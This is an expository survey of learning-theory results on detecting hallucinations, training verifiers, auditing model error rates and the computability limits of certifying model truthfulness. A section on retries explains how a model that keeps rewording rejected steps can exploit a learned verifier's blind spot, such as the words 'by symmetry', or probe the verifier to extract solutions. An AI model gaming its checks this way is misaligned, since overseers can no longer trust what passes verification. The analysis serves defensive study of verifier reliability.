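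Denials make this worse, because "the ferry sails on Wednesday" and "the ferry does not sail on Wednesday" form a correct pair whatever the timetable. If every candidate world settles every question, the adversary can present only such pairs, and the learner discovers nothing. The same collection of worlds would be easy to learn from true examples, because every true denial shows that the denied statement is false.

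Li and colleagues work out exactly which collections a learner can identify from clean pairs, assuming that each world contains at least one truth and one falsehood. The collection must satisfy Angluin's condition, and any two candidates that don't contain one another must share at least one true statement and together include every possible statement. Their theorems cover identification and generation, but a short argument extends the identification result to detection. When Karbasi and colleagues convert a detector into an identifier, they rely on the data to eliminate candidates that are too small, and pairs do this too. Such a candidate lacks some true statement, so it counts neither member of the pair containing that statement as true. Therefore, if detection is impossible from clean true examples, it is also impossible from clean pairs.

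Under corruption the comparison can go the other way. When learners received only supposedly true statements about the ferry that sails every day except one, a single false example was enough to make every learner fail. Suppose a learner receives pairs instead, and the cancelled day is day 3. Every correct pair must contain day 3, because "the ferry sails on day 3" is the only false statement. The learner counts, for each day, how many pairs leave it out. If the stream begins {3, 1}, {3, 2}, {1, 4}, {3, 5}, {3, 4}, {3, 6}, where {1, 4} is corrupt, day 3 is missing from one pair and every other day from at least four. As the stream continues, the count for day 3 stays at the number of corrupt pairs while every other count grows without limit. The learner can therefore identify the cancelled day despite any finite number of corrupt pairs, without knowing how many there are.

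This advantage depends on the collection. For every positive number k of errors, Li and colleagues found collections that a learner can identify from pairs but not from true examples, and others for which the reverse holds. For a learner to tolerate up to k corrupt pairs, any two candidates that don't contain one another must share at least 2k + 1 truths instead of one, and the tell-tale sets need a similar margin. If the number of corrupt pairs can grow without limit, even extremely slowly, no learner can tell any two worlds apart. The adversary repeats one pair that is correct in both worlds and only rarely inserts others, so that the whole stream fits either world. The learner fails even if the share of corrupt pairs tends to zero, in contrast to Mehrotra and colleagues' result for generation.

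A directed preference, such as "x is better than y", is a different signal. If "better" means that x is true and y is false, each comparison supplies one positive and one negative example. But if the losing statement is always "the ferry is a submarine", the learner gets true examples and little else. If "better" means clearer or more helpful, both answers may be true or both false, so the comparison doesn't show which are true. Karbasi and colleagues present their theorem as support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. The theorem supports that method only so far as those judgements label falsehoods correctly, which a preference ranking doesn't do in general.

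### Questions about the real world

The detectors discussed so far could not query whether a statement is true in the real world. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) gives generators that ability. At each step, the algorithm may pick any statement and query an oracle to learn whether it belongs to the target language.

For detection, unlimited questions of this kind are as good as labels. The detector can ask about the statements the model can produce one by one and flag the model at the first "no". Bai and colleagues proved the corresponding result for identification, which is possible for every countable collection if the learner can keep asking forever. Questions also have an advantage over labels, because the adversary no longer controls the delay. If the service stops after day 3 and the model claims every day, a detector that asks in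 order finds the error with its fourth question. For any model, the wait depends only on the position of the first error in the detector's list. The detector still can never certify a truthful model with infinitely many possible statements.

A fixed number of questions doesn't remove the impossibility. In the ferry example, the adversary can answer "yes" each time the detector queries a day, and extend the service at least to that day. Once the detector has used up its questions, it has only true examples left, and the adversary resumes extending the service after each verdict of "hallucinates". Similarly, Bai and colleagues proved that finitely many questions never make generation possible where it was impossible without them.

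A finite number of questions can still reduce the number of examples a generator needs. In *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise*, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) calculated that number for a finite list of candidates and truthful answers. For some simple classes of language, their upper bound grows exponentially with the number of candidates, and each permitted question lowers the bound as much as removing one candidate would. If k of the examples are false, the bound increases by only k times the number of candidates. These results apply to generation and don't imply comparable ones for detection.

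### Reasoning traces

Another way to enrich the data is to keep every example true and attach an explanation of why it is true. Models often learn better from material of this kind, such as commented code and mathematics with the steps written out. In *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace*, Peng, Saberi and Velegkas (2026) add such explanations to Gold's game. They assume that a machine decides which strings belong to the target language, and that each example comes with a full record of the steps by which the machine accepted it. They prove that with perfect records, a learner can identify every language that a computer program can recognise. Without the records, a learner cannot identify even the class of regular languages.

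A machine that recognises a regular language has a fixed number of internal states, and the record lists the states it passes through as it reads a string. After finitely many examples, every state and transition that can lead to acceptance has appeared in some record, so the learner can rebuild the relevant part of the machine and work out the language. For more powerful machines, the record also includes the contents of the machine's memory at each step, so it can be far longer than the example. Peng and colleagues also examine partial and corrupted records, and determine how much error still allows identification for different classes of language.

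Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, showed that much shorter annotations are enough and that they need not depend on a machine. They give each language a colouring function, which assigns one of a fixed set of colours to every possible string. The colour trace of a string lists the colours of its prefixes in order, from the empty string to the whole string. The adversary picks the target language and presents its strings in any order, each with its correct trace. If the alphabet has k symbols, then k + 1 colours (27 for the English alphabet) make every countable collection of non-empty languages identifiable in the limit.

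The colour of a beginning is the number of symbols that could come next and lead to a string in the language, plus one if the beginning is itself in the language. If no string in the language starts with that beginning, its colour is 1. To apply this to the ferry, write each day as a row of strokes, so that day 3 is "|||". The alphabet has one symbol, so two colours are enough. If the service stops after day 3, the trace of "|||" is 1, 2, 2, 1. The last colour is 1 because "|||" is in the language but adding more strokes cannot produce another member. If the service continues beyond day 3, the trace is 1, 2, 2, 2. The learner guesses "forever" until it receives a trace that ends in 1, which identifies the last day of service.

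The same idea works for any two languages where the smaller lies inside the larger. In any string that only the larger language contains, at some point the larger language allows something that the smaller one doesn't, either stopping there or continuing with a particular symbol. The larger language therefore gives the string up to that point a higher colour. Some string of the smaller language has the same beginning. If the smaller language is the target, that string eventually appears, with a colour too low for the larger language. So a learner that always guesses the first candidate consistent with both the examples and their traces discards every candidate that is too large, which true examples alone could not guarantee.

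Charikar and colleagues also allow a known number of wrong colours in every trace, but their construction then uses many more colours. With a 26-letter alphabet and one wrong colour per trace, it uses 140,608 instead of 27. The examples themselves must still be true.

### Whether labelled falsehoods are necessary

These theorems about traces concern identification, but Karbasi and colleagues' method of building a detector from an identifier works just as well when the identifier also receives traces. Combining these results, we can infer that informative traces make detection in the limit possible for every countable collection of non-empty worlds, without negative examples.

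It conflicts with Karbasi and colleagues' remark that expert feedback, particularly negative examples, is "fundamentally necessary" for detection. Their theorems don't prove that detection requires such feedback, and the paper lists other forms of feedback as a subject for future work.

Traces arguably contain implicit negative examples. In the ferry example, a trace that ends in 1 amounts to a statement that the ferry doesn't sail the next day. Charikar and colleagues also consider a simpler colouring that marks each beginning of a true string as true or false, which effectively labels falsehoods. This doesn't always work. In the ferry example, every beginning of a true row of strokes is also true, so the colouring never marks a false statement and doesn't help the learner.

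In their sequel, *Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) weaken the objection by replacing the whole trace with one bit, red or blue, at the end of each true string. They prove that this is enough for every countable collection of infinite languages. For each pair of candidates in which one lies inside the other, their basic construction picks a new string from the smaller language and colors it red if the smaller language is the target and blue if the larger one is. All other strings are blue. When the chosen string appears in red, the learner can discard the larger language.

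One bit is also enough for the ferry, although most of its candidate worlds are finite. Suppose every true statement about a sailing carries a stamp reading "temporary service" or "permanent service". If the stamp reads "temporary", the learner guesses the smallest world that fits the examples. Otherwise, it guesses that the ferry sails forever. After a single example stamped "temporary", the detector can flag the model that claims the ferry sails every day, although the stamp doesn't identify any particular day as false.

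A detector therefore needs some evidence against worlds that contain all the truths plus some falsehoods, but that evidence doesn't have to be labelled falsehoods. Charikar and colleagues' exact condition for identification with traces reflects this by adding one exception to Angluin's condition. A smaller candidate may contain the whole tell-tale set of a larger one if the two give different traces to at least one string of the smaller.

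Whoever supplies that evidence must already know a great deal. An annotator using the k + 1 scheme has to know every way a string could continue and still be true, and the learner has to know the colouring that each candidate world would produce. The one-bit construction also requires the annotator to know the rival worlds. Charikar and colleagues prove that a single two-colour scheme can work for all countable collections of infinite languages at once, so the annotator needn't know the rivals. But they also prove that no such scheme with a fixed number of colours can meet a standard mathematical test of explicitness, which practically any rule that people could write down would meet. Nobody has to design the records in Peng and colleagues' work, because the machine produces them in its normal operation. Their theorem does require that some machine decides what is true and that the learner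 can see its steps. Neither condition is guaranteed for the comments in a program or the steps in a model's written reasoning.

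## How many checked examples a verifier needs

A guarantee in the limit does not specify how many solutions an expert should label before a verifier goes into use. The finite-sample theory described earlier, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, provides such numbers for a learner that chooses from a class H of candidate verifiers. As before, ε is the tolerated error rate and δ is the tolerated risk of exceeding it. Balcan and colleagues (2025) calculated sample sizes for three versions of this task, and the results can differ by a factor of almost 400,000 for the same class of candidates.

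The calculations below use a class of 2^20 (1,048,576) candidate verifiers, an error tolerance of 5% and a confidence of 99%. They assume that one of the candidates is a perfect verifier, though the learner doesn't know which.

### Labelled solutions from a fixed source

In the simplest version, the examples are chains of reasoning from a fixed source, some correct and some faulty. A label marks the first faulty step in each faulty chain. Given a new chain from the same source, the verifier must accept it if it is correct and otherwise stop it at exactly the first faulty step. The learner can choose any candidate verifier that agrees with all the labels.

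The proof starts with a candidate that errs on 5% or more of chains. It agrees with any one random label with probability at most 0.95, and with all m labels with probability at most 0.95^m. There are at most |H| such candidates, so by adding their probabilities (a union bound), the chance that any of them agrees with all the labels is at most |H| × 0.95^m. This bound falls below δ once m reaches (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε. Here that is (13.86 + 4.61) / 0.05, or about 370 labelled chains. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 14 more.

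Counting candidates doesn't work for infinite classes, such as verifiers with an adjustable numerical setting. Learning theorists then use the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of examples on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, if verifiers all score steps in the same way and differ only in the cut-off above which they accept a step, they can produce either answer for a single step. But if two steps have different scores, no cut-off accepts the lower-scoring step and rejects the higher-scoring one. The VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many cut-offs. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. For chains of reasoning, Balcan and colleagues' bound also grows with the logarithm of the maximum length, so going from 10 steps to 1,000 triples that part of the bound.

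These formulas give a number of examples that is always enough, but a particular verifier may need far fewer. A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights has up to 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the formula for finite classes gives about 220 billion labelled chains. Nobody labels that many, and large networks often learn from far fewer. The figure of 370 is more useful for showing how the required number of examples grows than for planning how many to collect for a real verifier.

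### Why retries break the guarantee

The guarantee for labelled chains covers only chains from the original source, and a model that retries until the verifier accepts may produce chains unlike those. Suppose the learned verifier wrongly accepts any step that contains the words "by symmetry". If faulty chains with such steps make up one in 1,000 of the chains in the original source, they add only 0.1 percentage points to the verifier's error rate, well within the 5% tolerance. But a model that keeps rewording a rejected step may eventually try "by symmetry", and from then on it can get any step accepted by including those words. More labelled chains from the same source would do little to reveal the problem, because the source rarely contains such chains.

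If a model can't solve a problem, every chain of reasoning it produces for that problem is faulty, so every chain the verifier accepts is faulty too, however accurate the verifier is on average. A high average score is therefore weak evidence about the accepted answers to the hardest problems, which lead to the most retries.

### Complete lists of correct solutions

Balcan and colleagues call a verifier "trustable" if it stays reliable when a model retries. The problems still come from a fixed source, but the chains of reasoning can be anything. On at least 95% of new problems, the verifier must accept every correct solution and reject every faulty one, so no number of retries on those problems will get a faulty chain accepted.

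The learner trains such a verifier on a sample of problems, each with a complete list of its correct solutions. The list comes from what the paper calls a gold-standard reasoner, which could be a solver program that always works through a problem the same way. The theorem assumes that each problem has only a few correct solutions and that the set of possible steps is finite.

The complete list also supplies the negative examples, because any step that departs from every listed solution counts as faulty. Nobody has to write or label faulty chains. A problem with one ten-step solution and 1,000 possible steps at each point yields about 10,000 labelled beginnings of chains. A candidate verifier that accepts a faulty chain must also accept the step where that chain first departs from the list, and the training data include that step. The same union bound applies to problems instead of chains,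 so about 370 problems are enough.

The drawback is that the verifier accepts only proofs on the list, so it rejects valid proofs that the gold-standard reasoner never produces. When there is one solution per problem, a verifier that flags the first departure from it also reveals the solution. A model can try each of the 1,000 possible first steps until the verifier accepts one, repeat this for each later step, and complete the solution after at most 10,000 queries. Learning this kind of verifier is therefore about as hard as learning to solve the problems.

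Balcan and colleagues show that this equivalence can fail when the verifier only has to judge finished chains. In some logic puzzles, a program can quickly check whether a full set of true-or-false values meets every condition, but no one knows a fast way to find values that do.

### One correct solution per problem

Many problems have far more correct solutions than anyone could list, and a textbook usually prints only one. In the third version, each training problem comes with one randomly chosen correct solution, and the learner never receives a faulty one.

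The learner keeps every candidate verifier that accepts all the training solutions and combines them into one that accepts a new chain only if they all do. The perfect verifier is always among them, so the combined verifier never accepts a faulty chain, whatever the problem or the number of retries. It can still reject correct chains.

The verifier needs enough examples to make those rejections rare. Suppose the goal is to accept at least 90% of the correct solutions on at least 95% of problems. If the verifier missed this goal, it would reject more than 10% of the correct solutions on more than 5% of problems, which is more than 0.5% of all correct solutions. Keeping the overall rejection rate below 0.5% is therefore enough.

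The proof applies a union bound to every set of candidates that might remain together, because bounding each candidate separately doesn't limit how many correct solutions they reject together. For example, a thousand candidates could each reject a different 0.1% of correct solutions and together reject all of them. There are 2^|H| possible sets, so |H| ln 2 replaces ln |H| in the formula. The bound becomes (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (0.1 × 0.05), or about 145 million examples.

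| Training data | Number that is enough | Faulty chains | Correct chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and faulty chains, with labels | 370 chains | At most 5% of chains from the same source get a wrong verdict of either kind | Included in the same 5% |
| Problems with all their correct solutions | 370 problems | None accepted on 95% of problems | All accepted on those problems |
| Problems with one random correct solution each | 145 million problems | None accepted on any problem | At least 90% accepted on 95% of problems |

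The sample sizes in the table come with different guarantees, so they can't be used to rank the three kinds of data by efficiency. Suppose the ferry from the previous section sails on all but one of 1,048,576 days, and there is one candidate verifier for each possible cancelled day. A verifier that accepts every claimed sailing is wrong about only one day. If all days are equally common in the source, it meets the 5% target without any training. But it fails the strictest goal, because it accepts the one statement it should reject.

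Balcan and colleagues use a class of this kind to prove that a sample size proportional to |H| is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose the learner has 262,144 true examples, a quarter of the number of days. At least 786,432 days have not appeared, and the cancelled day is equally likely to be any of them. To accept even half of the true sailings, the verifier must accept about 262,144 of the days that have not appeared, or about a third of them, so it accepts the cancelled day with probability about one third. No learning rule can do better, because the examples contain no further information about which day was cancelled.

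The 145 million figure still overestimates how many examples this class needs. The combined verifier accepts exactly the days that have appeared in its examples, and about 2.4 million random examples would cover 90% of the days. A single example labelled false would identify the cancelled day, and labels give the same advantage in the limit theorems.

Intersection-closed classes, in which the combined verifier is always one of the original candidates, can need far fewer examples than other classes of the same size. Suppose there are 20 possible axioms, and each candidate verifier permits a different subset of them, which again makes 2^20 candidates. The learner can accept only chains whose axioms have all appeared in correct solutions. This rule is the combined verifier, and it is also one of the candidates, so the simple union bound applies. About 3,700 solutions are enough for the same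 guarantee that needed 145 million in the general case.

Whether a real subject is more like the axioms example or the ferry example depends on where its errors lie. Routine algebra seems close to the axioms, since a rule that is valid in one correct solution is generally valid in the next. Advice on combining medicines may be closer to the ferry, because thousands of examples of harmless combinations do little to help identify a dangerous one. In both cases, the guarantee that the verifier never accepts a faulty chain holds only if the class contains a perfect verifier and the training solutions are correct. Experts sometimes mislabel solutions, and training on one faulty solution labeled as correct could rule out the perfect verifier.

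### Learning from mistakes during use

In their 2026 sequel, Balcan and colleagues drop the assumption that chains come from a fixed source. The verifier judges one chain after another, and each chain may depend on all the earlier verdicts. After every verdict, an expert reveals the first faulty step, if there is one. The aim is to limit the verifier's total number of mistakes, however long the sequence continues.

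If both kinds of mistake count equally, the verifier can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, the verifier eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. With 2^20 candidates, this can happen at most 20 times.

A verifier that must never accept a faulty step has to reject any step that at least one remaining candidate rejects. A wrong rejection may eliminate only that one candidate, so the verifier can make up to |H| − 1 mistakes, or 1,048,575 in this case. The ferry with one cancelled day reaches this maximum because the verifier has to reject every sailing the first time it comes up. With the 20 axioms, the verifier makes at most 20 mistakes under the same rule, because each mistake reveals a new permitted axiom.

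If the verifier in the ferry example is allowed one wrong acceptance, it can accept every day until the expert marks one as cancelled, and it makes only one mistake in total. Balcan and colleagues also give a general limit on total mistakes for finite classes. For 2^20 candidates, the limit is 1,447 if one wrong acceptance is allowed and 184 if two are. But they also describe an infinite class in d dimensions for which the number of mistakes is unlimited unless the verifier is allowed at least d − 1 wrong acceptances.

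A wrong acceptance does little harm in this setting because an expert catches it straight away. After release, the same mistake might go unnoticed and the system might build on it. These results therefore support being slightly lenient while experts are still checking the verdicts, but give much less reason to be lenient afterwards.

The sequel also shows how a learned verifier can make retries useful. A model with a 50% chance of producing a correct next step whenever the steps so far are correct would complete a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the model gets up to 15 tries per step, it fails on fewer than one problem in 1,600. For a learned verifier, Balcan and colleagues prove bounds on how often the combined system gives a wrong solution and how often it answers "I don't know". The bound on wrong solutions depends on how often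 the verifier accepts wrong steps. Rejecting correct steps mainly adds to the "I don't know" answers.

To get these bounds, the verifier has to train on the model's reactions to its own verdicts. Records of the model working with a perfect verifier are not enough, because they never include what the model does after a wrong rejection. Balcan and colleagues construct a model that responds to a wrong rejection by proposing a particular faulty step that almost never appears in the records. A verifier trained only on m of these records must either reject a constant share of good steps or accept faulty ones at a rate of order d/m, where d is the VC dimension. Interactive training lowers the rate of wrong acceptances to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors, but an expert has to label the new attempts unless complete lists of solutions are available.

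### What poor judgement implies for generation

The results so far concern verifiers that judge text they did not generate. Kalai and colleagues connect a model's ability to judge statements with its ability to generate true ones. Their theorem is about base models, which have been pretrained to predict a large body of text but not trained further to be more helpful or accurate.

The Is-It-Valid problem supplies a test for such a model. Half the test items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The base model can serve as the classifier. If there are |E| possible errors, an item counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. For a set V of valid statements, the theorem states that

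error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

In this formula, δ measures how badly the model is calibrated, not the confidence level used earlier. It is the difference between the probability that the model produces a statement above the cut-off and the probability that the training distribution does. When δ is large, just scaling all the probabilities above the cut-off up or down can reduce the training loss, so pretraining tends to make δ small.

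Suppose every statement gives someone's birthday, so each person has one true date and 364 false ones. If the model misclassifies 20% of test items and δ is 1%, its error rate must be at least 40% − 0.3% − 1%, or 38.7%. The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as it is for a model that knows no birthdays and picks dates at random. All its probabilities fall below the cut-off, so it classifies every statement as an error and is wrong on half the test. Its δ is zero, so the bound gives an error rate of at least 99.7%, and the actual rate, 364/365, is also 99.7% after rounding.

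The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. If the model gives an error a probability above 1/|E|, it generates that error at least twice as often as the error appears in the test. If it gives valid statements too little probability, the missing probability must go elsewhere. Calibration prevents much of it from going to statements above the cut-off, and the valid statements below the cut-off can take at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

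For facts that follow no pattern, the misclassification rate depends on how much the training data leave out. If 20% of the birthday examples concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of future examples will concern people who are absent from the training data. This way of estimating the unseen share goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Kalai and colleagues use it to prove that a calibrated base model should err on roughly 20% of birthdays. The exact bound subtracts a term that depends on the number of training examples. For a million examples, that term is almost 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8%. For 100 million examples, it is about 18%.

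Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the bound without prompts or "I don't know" answers. They warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of well-known articles, or about facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues add that a question-and-answer database with a calculator could avoid errors by replying "I don't know" to any question that neither can answer. Such a system is badly calibrated in their sense, and training after pretraining can also make a language model less well calibrated. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

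The theorem puts no limit on separate checkers, because the misclassification rate in the formula is that of the base model used as a classifier. A checker with access to a register of births could classify every birthday correctly while the model still guessed. A checker trained only on the same text as the model would have no more information than the model about birthdays missing from that text, but it could be sound, though incomplete, by rejecting every date it can't confirm.

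Even that strategy requires the checker to remember which facts it has encountered. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) studies a checker with limited memory that must recognise a set of random facts among a much larger number of plausible claims. It assumes the training data are perfect and include every fact. If the checker accepts all the facts and wrongly accepts a share f of the false claims, it needs at least log₂(1/f) bits of memory per fact. That is about 6.6 bits if f is 1%, and about 20 bits if f is one in a million.

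By this formula, a checker with 6.6 bits per fact could cut its false acceptances from 1% to about 0.4%, but only by rejecting 10% of the true facts. Raising the score needed for acceptance reduces false acceptances but increases rejections of true facts, and it can't bring both below the limit. Guo and Li observe the same tendency in small networks trained on random strings and in larger language models tuned on real book numbers (ISBNs). Looking facts up in an external source removes the limit, because the checker no longer has to store them.

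### Asking whether an output is valid

A learner can also use a validity check to improve the model. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that receives valid examples and can ask an oracle whether any other output is valid. The oracle might be a person or, for code, a compiler. The learner must produce a model that almost never generates invalid outputs and fits the examples nearly as well as the best fully valid model in a given family.

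Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner that has to choose a model from that family can need a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while a learner free to go outside the family always needs only a polynomial number. In one example, each model in the family outputs 0 half the time and a number of its own the other half. The training data contain only 0, and just one of the other numbers is valid. To find the right model, the learner has to ask about one number after another. If it may use a model from outside the family, it can output 0 every time.

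Their algorithm fits the best model that avoids all known errors, draws outputs from it and checks each one with the oracle. If all are valid, it stops. Otherwise it adds the new errors to its list and fits another model. If this continues for too many rounds, it picks one of the earlier models at random, keeps only the outputs that some later model could also produce, and replaces the rest with a known valid output. The later models were fitted to avoid more errors, so this filter removes most of the invalid outputs.

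These are worst-case numbers. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, found conditions under which a learner can ensure validity with fewer questions. If the set of valid outputs belongs to a class of VC dimension D, and every well-fitting model is valid at least a constant share of the time, then about D/ε questions are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. If the model family contains the true distribution, the learner needs no questions, because fitting enough valid examples already makes errors rare.

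That last result is consistent with the birthday bound because the two apply to different amounts of data. A family that can represent every possible set of birthdays for a million people has 365^1,000,000 members. The required sample grows with the logarithm of the family's size (about 5.9 million) divided by the tolerated error rate, so an error rate of 1% requires hundreds of millions of examples. With that many examples, hardly any birthday would appear only once if the people were all equally common in the data.

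### Auditing a finished model

Measuring the error rate of a finished model takes far fewer checks than training a verifier or a better model. Hanneke and colleagues note that the number of outputs to check grows only with (1/ε) ln(1/δ), where δ is again the tolerated risk, and doesn't depend on the model's size or on how many different statements it can make. The earlier sample of 300 true statements, which put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, therefore gives the same bound for a model of any size.

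Stricter targets need proportionally larger samples. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs without a single error, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million. An audit that finds an error can still put an upper limit on the error rate. One error among 300 outputs gives a limit of about 1.6%, compared with 1% if there were no errors.

The result applies only to the distribution from which the outputs were sampled, including the mix of prompts. Suppose a model gets half of all questions about medicine doses wrong and everything else right, and one in 1,000 audit prompts is about doses. The overall error rate is 0.05%, and the model has an 86% chance of passing 300 checks without an error. A hospital that used it only for questions about doses would get a wrong answer half the time. To estimate the error rate for that use, the auditor would have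 to sample from the hospital's own questions.

Repeated audits weaken the guarantee much as retries weaken a verifier's. If a company tests 20 versions of a model, each with an error rate of 1%, and releases the first to pass 300 checks without an error, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Checking about 600 fresh outputs from each version, only twice as many, brings that chance back down to 5%.

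## What computability and complexity theory rule out

Better data would ease most of the limits described so far, but the broadest impossibility claims concern what computer programs can do regardless of the data they receive. Some are about computability, which is whether any program can do a task given unlimited time. Others are about complexity, which is how much time the task takes.

### A truth built to defeat every model on a list

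Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that for every language model there is a possible world in which it hallucinates. They treat a model as a program that gives one answer to every prompt, and the truth as a function that assigns each prompt its only correct answer. The model trains on any number of prompts with their correct answers. By their definition, it hallucinates if it gets at least one prompt wrong at every stage of training.

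The proof is a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor used in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose the prompts ask how many passengers the ferry carried on day 1, day 2 and so on. List the models in order and write down their answers:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 15 | 20 | 40 |
| Model 3 | 12 | 25 | 35 |
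| First version of the truth | 11 | 21 | 36 |
| Second version of the truth | 11 | 31 | 41 |

In the first version, a diagonal construction, the correct number for day n is model n's answer for that day plus one. Every model is then wrong on at least one day, even if the list never ends. In the second version, the correct number for day n is one more than the largest answer that models 1 through n give for that day, so model n is wrong every day from day n onward.

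Training doesn't help, because each stage of a model's training gets its own row. Xu and colleagues use a numbering that fixes the truth about all the training examples before the construction reaches that row. The construction then makes the truth differ from the row's answer on a day outside the training data.

The argument requires a list of models that a program can write out. One such list contains every model that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the prompt's length. Xu and colleagues note that this covers all current models. There is therefore a single set of correct answers that every model on the list gets wrong somewhere. For any other model, the argument can use a list of that model's own training stages.

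However, a program can compute this truth by running the listed models and adding one. That program answers every question correctly, although it is too slow to be on the list of polynomial-time models. The proof therefore shows that any such list leaves out some program, but not that any world is beyond all programs. Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable in the real world because their formal world is part of it. Their conclusion holds for some contrived questions, such as "What is one more than the number you are about to give?" But the proof gives no reason to expect errors about passenger numbers or medicine, which don't depend on what models answer.

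More computing power would remove this obstacle, unlike the one in the proof about the ferry that may sail forever. Every program is a finite text, so the computable truths are countable. A learner with unlimited computing power could go through a list of them, guess the first one that fits the examples, and eventually settle on the right one. But no program can write out that list, because the diagonal argument would produce a computable truth missing from it.

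Xu and colleagues infer that no model can eliminate its hallucinations by checking itself. They say their theorem doesn't apply to a model with outside help, such as a database, and that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues' question-and-answer database is therefore compatible with the theorem.

### Checking a program on every input

Perfect knowledge of what is true would not make it possible to certify every model automatically. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) assume a judge that can correctly assess any single output, and ask whether a program could certify that a model's outputs will always satisfy the judge. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no program can decide this for every model. The theorem covers any property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. Unless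 all programs have the property or none do, no program can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program P, we can build a model that responds to prompt number n by running P for n steps. The model answers "1 + 1 = 3" if P has stopped by then and "1 + 1 = 2" otherwise. It is truthful on every prompt exactly when P runs forever, so a detector that worked for every model could be used to determine whether any program stops.

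In Karbasi and colleagues' game, the detector can't determine which world is real. Here the truth is simple arithmetic and the detector has the model's code, but it can't predict all of the model's infinitely many outputs. It can still succeed in the limit by starting with the verdict that the model is truthful, trying the prompts one at a time, and changing its verdict at the first falsehood. Rice's theorem rules out a detector that always stops with a correct verdict.

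Melo and colleagues suggest that if systems are built so that they always halt, their other properties become decidable. The model in the proof already always halts, so this works only if the inputs also have a maximum length. If inputs have L bits, a checker can try all 2^L of them. For 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, that is roughly 10^301 prompts, so the check is possible only in principle.

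Although no procedure can check every program, some programs can be checked. A program that always prints "1 + 1 = 2" is obviously truthful, and engineers can restrict themselves to designs they know how to check. Melo and colleagues recommend building models from components with proven properties. In one of their designs, a judge examines every output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. If the judge is a sound verifier for single statements, this design provides a guarantee about the whole model without any analysis of the model's code. The remaining difficulty is building the verifier, which nobody has done for most subjects.

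A particular method of proof can fail on an individual program. For any formal proof system that covers arithmetic and contains no contradictions, one can build a model that responds to prompt n by examining every proof of up to n symbols. It answers "1 + 1 = 3" if any of them ends in a contradiction, and "1 + 1 = 2" otherwise. Because the system contains no contradictions, the model is always truthful. But proving this within the system would also prove the system's own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed to be impossible. A stronger system can prove the model truthful, but it can't prove its own consistency either, so it has the same limitation with a model that searches its proofs. A sound checker that relies on one such system must therefore leave some truthful models uncertified.

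*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers whether the finite size of real computers avoids these limits. Exhaustive search can settle any property of one fixed finite system, but a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot shows that no program can decide which properties hold in finite systems of every size. For example, anyone can check the first n prompts of the model that runs P for a given n, but checking them for every n means determining whether P ever stops.

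Gumbau Mezquita also applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite their own code. For sufficiently disruptive kinds of change, no program can decide for every system whether its safety status will stay the same after its next change. The result still allows a system that accepts only changes with a checkable proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita includes proof-carrying code among the available safeguards, each of which gives up some generality, speed or exactness. For a fact-checking system, a loss of generality may be acceptable.

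### Infinitely many errors with a tiny total probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the diagonal argument in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They construct a single ground truth on which every possible program errs for infinitely many prompts. No program can compute this ground truth, because that program's output would have to differ from itself.

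They reply that the number of bad prompts matters less than how likely those prompts are. Suppose users ask about day 1 half the time, day 2 a quarter of the time, day 3 an eighth of the time and so on. A model that is right about the first 20 days and wrong about all later ones is wrong on infinitely many possible questions, but on only about one in a million of the questions users ask.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training method can push the probability of hallucination below any positive level, with any confidence short of certainty, whatever the truth and whatever the distribution of prompts. The theorem has several assumptions:

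- The training prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts in later use.
- Every prompt has at least one acceptable answer, and every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- There is enough training data.
- To calculate in advance how much is enough, the trainer must know something about prompt lengths, such as that at least 99% of prompts have 20 characters or fewer. The theorem requires a minimum share of this kind for every length, and the shares must approach 100%.

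Without the knowledge of lengths, some amount of data is still enough for each distribution, but nobody can say beforehand how much.

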